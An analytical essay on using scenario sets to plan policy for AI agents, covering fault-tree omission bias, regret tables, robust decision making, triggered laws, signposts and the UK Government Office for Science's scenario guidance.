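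Garage mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did the same, giving 21.5% where other mechanics' answers implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That slightly understates the difference, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into "all other problems", compared with 16% and 28% for the other participants. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so this is weak evidence that expertise helps.

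The instructions had told everyone that the listed categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, so such a warning evidently isn't enough. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A short list of ways that agents could do harm might likewise make the total risk seem smaller. Describing each item in more detail probably wouldn't help, since *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; a reprint of the original paper) found that adding detail to the branches had only small effects.

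Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The first would call for scenario writers to search for futures they had overlooked, the second to define their scenarios more sharply, and the third to be more candid about how they chose the set.

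The experiment involved cars, and its "correct" answers came from other people's estimates, not from records of breakdowns. Forecasters who know that AI has repeatedly surprised people may leave more room for the unexpected. But omissions from AI scenarios are presumably harder to notice, because a car has a limited number of parts and a mechanic has seen most of them fail, while nobody has comparable experience of the futures of AI.

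### Ways to cover more

An analyst can always make a set of scenarios exhaustive by adding one called "none of the above", which lets the probabilities add up to 100%. But the fault-tree participants had such a category and gave it too low a probability, and a minister can't prepare for an unspecified scenario.

Describing the largest part of the residual is more useful. For agents, that is probably the middle, where they are qualified in between 20 and 94 categories at the end of 2030. Suppose the middle accounts for 0.15 of the 0.2 residual, and an analyst estimates a 20% chance of harm there. The overall chance then lies between 17.4% and 22.4%, a range a quarter as wide as the original. The 20% estimate could be wrong, but other people can now examine it.

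A set with many scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. For its first set, the Government Office for Science took two extremes on each of five axes, which gave 32 combinations. Its analysts discarded the ones that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and scoring each axis from 1 to 5 would give 15,625. Nobody will read 64 narratives and work out a policy's effects in each. Discarding combinations is also risky, because a future that seems incoherent to experts may happen anyway.

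Analysts can also search for surprises directly, by imagining that it is 2031 and none of their scenarios came true, then explaining why. Slovic and colleagues list ways that experts have overlooked disasters, and some of these may apply to agents. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire disabled all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Thousands of companies that rely on the same model could similarly fail on the same day. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and the average yearly damage went up. If agents rarely made mistakes, employers might dismiss the people who used to catch them, and each remaining mistake could then do more damage.

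Searching for missing scenarios takes little effort, but nobody can tell when the search is complete. It can also make forecasters overestimate the likelihood of the futures they have just imagined, as Tetlock's scenario exercises did.

For most purposes, a good compromise is to add the middle as a fourth scenario and keep a small named residual for outcomes that fit none of the four. Ownership and the law can then vary within each scenario, so that parity with people gets one projection if there are two suppliers of agents and another if there are twenty. This is more complicated than Lazar's three sentences, but a reader can still remember it.

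### Whether a set has to be exhaustive

Missing scenarios weaken some conclusions but not others. A projection of how parity would affect clerical jobs is just as sound if the analyst never considered specialised agents. Comparisons between two listed scenarios also hold. Planners who find that a training programme would fail in one plausible scenario have learned something important, however many other scenarios are missing.

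An incomplete set of scenarios can't support conclusions about every future. Success in all the listed scenarios doesn't show that the programme is safe, and eliminating all but one doesn't show that the last will happen. When estimating the overall chance of harm, the residual (the probability of unlisted scenarios) matters only if it could change the decision. If the chance of harm is between 14.4% and 34.4%, a government that would act on any chance above 10% can act without knowing more about the residual, but one that would act only above 25% needs to know more before it can decide.

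An incomplete set of scenarios is most misleading when its omissions follow a pattern. Lazar reports that in 2023 he and Alondra Nelson criticized the focus on AI's worst outcomes because it provides no guidance for much likelier worlds that avoid those outcomes but still change irreversibly. Sets made up of distinct, memorable futures can similarly leave out intermediate outcomes. For example, none of Lazar's three futures describes agents that are qualified for half of all computer work. Such a future is less memorable, but those agents could put millions of people out of work.

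## Testing policies against the scenarios

Policymakers can use scenarios to find where a policy would fail before anyone knows which future is coming. Analysts call this stress-testing. Policymakers list their options, including doing nothing, and estimate how each would turn out in every scenario. Then they look for an option with tolerable results in all of them. They also choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show which scenario is unfolding and when to change course.

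A college that trains clerks could consider three policies. Keeping its current intake works well if agents stall and badly if they reach parity, while closing the course does the reverse. Splitting the two-year course into two one-year certificates costs more to run, but lets students switch to something else halfway through. The college can compare these options without saying how likely each scenario is, because every estimate is conditional on a scenario.

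Writing out how a policy would work, step by step, helps expose gaps in it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling very advanced AI turn out to have serious flaws when somebody tries to describe a plausible future in which they help. For example, if a law lets a minister halt a dangerous training run, a scenario writer has to say who tells the minister about the run and what happens if the company sues.

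### A regret table

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a scenario than the best available policy would have done there. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, write the regret of policy $j$ in future $f$, by some measure of success $m$, as

$$\text{Regret}_m(j,f) = \max_{j'}\,\text{Performance}_m(j',f) - \text{Performance}_m(j,f)$$

where $j'$ runs through all the available policies. Suppose a government can wait, pass a law whose powers start only when a trigger is met, or restrict agents now. The table gives an invented loss for each option in each scenario, with the regret in brackets. The regret is the option's loss minus the smallest loss in the same column.

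| Option | Stall | Computer-use parity | Superhuman breadth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (6) | 30 (23) | 23 |
| Triggered powers | 2 (2) | 4 (0) | 15 (8) | 8 |
| Restrict now | 10 (10) | 6 (2) | 7 (0) | 10 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest; here, that is the triggered powers. A more cautious rule compares only the worst possible loss under each option, which is 30, 15 and 10 respectively, so it selects restricting now. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods from climate economics, describes the cautious rule as often too conservative, but adds that no method gives policymakers a unique answer.

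People willing to state probabilities don't need either rule. Earlier, one person gave stall, parity and breadth weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gave them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The first expects to lose 6 by waiting, 3.9 with triggered powers and 8.5 by restricting now, so she prefers triggered powers. The second expects to lose 19, 9.3 and 6.9 respectively, and so prefers to restrict now.

Lempert and colleagues recommend asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. With these losses, triggered powers beat restricting now as long as

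$$P(\text{breadth}) < P(\text{stall}) + \tfrac{1}{4}P(\text{parity})$$

and waiting is best only for someone who gives a stall more than 75%. Two people can often settle whether they are on the same side of such a line even if they can't agree on exact figures.

### What an omitted future does to the table

Suppose the government's analysts overlooked a future in which capable agents become free to download before the trigger is met. The triggered powers can't recall the copies but still burden companies that obey the law, so using them does more harm than waiting. The losses in this future are 12 for waiting, 20 for triggered powers and 9 for restricting now, which makes the regrets 3, 11 and 0. The largest regrets across all four futures become 23, 11 and 10, so restricting now is the best choice by this measure.

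The original three scenarios haven't changed, and the new future might be unlikely. But Savage's rule doesn't weight futures by likelihood, so anyone who wants a particular answer can look for a future that produces it.

Adding a bad option can have the same effect. With the three original scenarios, we could include a total ban on agents, with losses of 40 in a stall, 30 at parity and 4 if agents surpass people at everything. Hardly anyone would choose the ban, but it lowers the smallest loss under superhuman breadth from 7 to 4, which raises the largest regret of the triggered powers from 8 to 11. Restricting now still has a largest regret of 10, so it becomes the winner. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge several such faults in Savage's rule, including that participants can manipulate it by misstating the weight they give to different futures. The table is more useful for showing where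 each option fails than for picking a winner.

### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method for decisions in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. A robust policy does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, by the standards of everyone involved, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

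They consider any small set of scenarios arbitrary, so they use a computer to generate hundreds to millions. Analysts start with a model that connects policies to outcomes, and vary everything in it that they are unsure about. The computer calculates every policy's regret in every future, and the analysts choose a policy that seems to do well in almost all of them. The computer then searches for futures in which that policy does badly, and the analysts revise the policy and start again.

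Their main example was economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. No fixed policy was robust. They did better with a policy that set an environmental target and relaxed it if meeting it cost too much. They then looked for futures in which that policy would fail too.

The government in the regret table could revise its options in the same way. It might add a second trigger to the law, so that the powers also start when a developer is about to release a capable agent for download. If this raises the loss by 1 in each of the original scenarios but cuts it from 20 to 10 in the omitted future, the largest regret falls from 11 to 9, below the 10 for restricting now. Supporters of restrictions can improve their option too. If making the restrictions expire during a stall reduces the loss there from 10 to 7, their largest regret falls to 7, which is again the lowest of the options.

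The search can also produce the scenarios. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, studied scenario discovery, a technique that groups the futures in which a policy misses its goals and treats each group as a scenario. Lazar starts from what agents might be able to do, whereas scenario discovery starts from a policy and identifies the conditions under which it would fail. For the clerical college, this might produce a scenario that depends little on capability, such as large employers adopting agents within a year of each other.

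The method's weakness for agents is that no well-tested model of their effects exists, and a million runs of a bad model can all repeat the same mistake. Lempert and colleagues prefer including some impossible futures to leaving out one that matters, but a simulation can vary only the factors someone thought to include. A small table that several ministries have debated may be more trustworthy than a large simulation that few of them understand.

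### Plans that change on a trigger

Robust policies are often adaptive, meaning they specify in advance how to respond to new information. Assumption-Based Planning, which RAND's James Dewar developed and the US Army has used, divides an adaptive plan into shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts. Shaping actions are meant to influence which future occurs, and hedging actions limit the damage if a bad one does. The college can do little to shape the future of agents, but its one-year certificates are a hedge.

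Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so they can postpone a hard choice or leave it to their successors. A promise to "monitor developments" commits nobody to anything. A real adaptive plan specifies the measurement, the threshold for acting, the person who has to act and the money set aside for it.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Adaptive plans are a natural response. A law with a trigger lets governments prepare early and act later, but it works only if the warning comes soon enough.

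That condition is hard to meet when agents improve quickly. Suppose a government wants its powers in force by the time agents can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or about 173 hours. If time horizons double every four months and passing the law takes 18 months, the horizon grows about 23-fold in that time. The trigger would have to be a horizon of about 8 hours, which agents passed in early 2026. If the legislature passes the law beforehand and a minister needs only six months to bring the powers into force, the trigger can be about 61 hours. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that AI systems may change abruptly and that the effects may spread quickly to connected systems, so even a short delay can be too long.

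Several authors applied these ideas to AI in 2026. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes a framework that ministries and courts could use whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. These institutions would track how long agents can work alone and how reliable the agents are in each field, so that they notice when new kinds of delegation or harm become plausible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply a similar idea to national security. They want the United States to make avoiding strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many later options open as it can.

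*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tests existing rules by raising AI's autonomy in three steps. First a person keeps control and uses AI as an aid, then the person delegates a limited task and reviews the result, and finally the AI acts with standing authority and little review. The breakpoint is the first step at which a university's documents no longer link the activity to an accountable person. Any organisation could run the same test on its expense policy with little effort. However, the test covers only the written rules, which may work better or worse in practice depending on what staff do.

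Governments could also limit the pace of change instead of waiting for a threshold. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. The paper proves that an adaptive cap on how fast the company can expand gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process turns out to be. The cap is also the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon. The proof holds within the paper's model, but a real regulator would struggle to measure the use of agents that anyone can download.

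*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that every pacing rule fixes one outcome and lets another vary. If nobody knows how quickly safety research will produce results, a rule can cap the risk or set the date of the next system, but it can't guarantee both.

### Signposts for the three agent scenarios

The tests in the earlier definitions won't settle which scenario has happened until December 2030, which is too late for most preparations. The thresholds below apply to the end of 2028, so they would give about two years' warning. They are all judgment calls.

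| Measurement | Points to a stall | Points to parity | Points to superhuman breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of computer work, out of 100, with a qualified agent | Fewer than 10 | At least 50, all by one agent | At least 80, all by one agent |
| OSWorld 2.0 jobs that an agent completes at no more than a person's cost | Under 60% | Over 90% | No separate threshold |
| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | None | At least a quarter | A larger share than of experts' designs |
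| Claims that large insurers pay without a person checking | Under 5% | Over half, with no rise in costly errors | No separate threshold |
| How many times faster AI makes algorithmic progress | No threshold | No threshold | At least 3, at two or more developers |

If agents qualify in fewer than 10 categories at the end of 2028, the number could double by 2030 and still fit the definition of a stall. Under the formula in *AI 2027*, tripling the usual rate of algorithmic progress would double the overall pace of progress, but agents could still keep some of their weaknesses. The insurance figure depends on adoption as well as ability, so a low figure would be weak evidence of low ability if agents did well in the tests.

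A government could decide in advance how to respond to signs of each scenario. Signs of parity might lead it to stop funding courses that teach only how to operate software, and signs of superhuman breadth might lead it to send outside inspectors to test models before developers use them internally.

Any single measurement used as a signpost can mislead. Suppose each signpost has a 10% chance of a false alarm every year and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Over four yearly checks, one signpost has a 34% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Requiring two independent signposts to agree cuts this to about 4%, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a real change in a given year from 80% to 64%. One signpost should therefore be enough for cheap steps that are easy to reverse, such as commissioning more tests, while expensive steps should require two.

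Developers may also manoeuvre around a fixed threshold. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that fixed thresholds encourage this, and proposes a trigger based on how fast capabilities are rising across the largest developers. The paper borrows from Basel III, the international rules that can require banks to hold more capital during a lending boom. Companies would find it harder to time their releases around such a trigger. But if agents reached a dangerous level slowly, the trigger might never go off, so a government would do well to use it alongside a fixed threshold.

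### What the UK government tells its officials

The Government Office for Science wrote its scenarios for this kind of testing, and left out UK government action so that officials could add their own policies. Its June 2026 guidance tells officials to ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their plan would fail, what they would need to measure to know which scenario was developing, and whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely. Each department has to choose its own measurements and thresholds.

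The guidance recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they judge a policy against all five scenarios and look for actions that are useful in several. In the third, they imagine shocks, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can test a very general system in all its uses, or a leading technology company that falls behind and doesn't catch up. Backcasting suits a government that can influence the outcome, while the clerical college would get more from stress-testing.

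The health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, then refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry. This focused the exercise on how the health service would use advanced AI, but it also removed both scenarios in which progress slows. The department therefore couldn't test what would happen if a hospital cut its administrative staff because it expected reliable agents, and those agents never came.

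The Government Office for Science's earlier set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from 2023 but only became public in April 2025. It named three "low regret" areas for action: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and working with other countries. These are sensible, but showing that they are low regret would require comparing them with other uses of the money.

The 2026 update treats the effect on jobs as a separate uncertainty, where the 2023 set combined it with how widely people use AI. It replaces AI Disappoints with Slow Burn, in which companies keep finding new uses for AI even as progress slows. The successor to AI "Wild West" has a capability score of 1, down from 3. Scores are relative to the AI of the time, so the lower score represents a slowdown, not necessarily weaker AI. The office also merged two scenarios about dangerous advanced AI and added a more hopeful one,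 Augmented Growth. A department that tested a policy against the 2023 set should therefore test it again against the new one.

### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

There is little evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) noted that few researchers had measured the effects of using either scenarios or forecasts. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* describes a similar shortage of evidence in environmental policy. It adds that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from key people or are not part of an organisation's routines.

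Early experiments, which used students, gave conflicting results on whether scenarios made people more or less confident. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Their participants also said their decisions were better, but people who have just spent hours on an exercise may not judge it reliably.

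Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016), in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, describe more realistic tests, with professionals who were planning transport infrastructure. Two to six days before a workshop, and before seeing any of its four scenarios, each participant judged whether to invest in various elements of the network, so the researchers could compare these answers with later ones. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-range Investment Decisions*, the academic paper on the three experiments, reports that using several scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. They favoured an investment more after working with a scenario in which it was useful, and less after one in which it wasn't.

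This shows that experts take scenarios seriously, but not that their decisions improved. It also suggests that whoever selects the scenarios has some influence over the result. An official who works through only the three advanced-AI scenarios may like a policy she would have rejected after reading Slow Burn.

Crisis exercises have a similar limitation. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of RAND exercises about an AI emergency with a biological threat. The exercises suggested that the US government needs better biological surveillance and early warning, better monitoring of how AI spreads, and prepared playbooks. Officials might have reached the same list without the exercises. Researchers could test this by giving some teams scenarios, some forecasts and some neither, then comparing their choices with what happens. Agents suit such a test because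 a decision about next year's training budget can prove right or wrong within a year or two.

### Objections to using a set of scenarios

Readers may naturally treat the middle scenario as the forecast and plan for it. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of a forecasting textbook, says that analysts usually present a best, a middle and a worst case. Parity is likewise the middle scenario here, between stalling and superhuman breadth. In the UK set, the third of the five scenarios is Augmented Growth, so an official who chose the middle one would be planning for an economic boom with stable employment.

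Readers can settle on whichever scenario seems least extreme, even when an even number of scenarios leaves no exact middle. A better safeguard is to require an estimate for every scenario before anyone approves a policy. In the regret table, a minister who considered only parity would choose the triggered powers, which is also the choice under Savage's rule, without learning that they lose 15 if agents surpass people at everything. Publishing probabilities would also help, because readers could see how likely the scenarios other than the middle one are.

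A more serious complaint is that a set of scenarios can justify anything. The regret table supports this complaint, since adding one new future or one hopeless option was enough to change the winner. The best protection is to settle the scenarios and the measure of success before scoring any policy, and to let the policy's opponents add futures. Analysts should also publish every loss and state what would reverse the result. Someone who disagrees can then say which number is wrong, which is much harder with a minister's unexplained preference. An option that does worse than another in every scenario stays worse however likely each scenario is, although someone might still think of a new future in which it does better.

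Some critics say that scenarios feed hype about AI, and the published sets give them some support. The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely benign futures out of its 2023 set because it had excluded government action, which most of its experts thought was needed, and because it wanted problems for officials to solve. That is reasonable when testing policies, which should be tested under difficult conditions, but a newspaper reader could easily conclude that the government expected trouble in every case. The Centre for Future Generations goes further and says that futures without disruption are unlikely, which is a forecast and needs separate evidence.

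Stress-testing can also counter hype if the scenarios include a convincing stall. A campaigner who considers only superhuman agents will overlook the loss of 10 from restricting now if agents stay unreliable, and a salesman who considers only parity will overlook the cost of rehiring the clerks.
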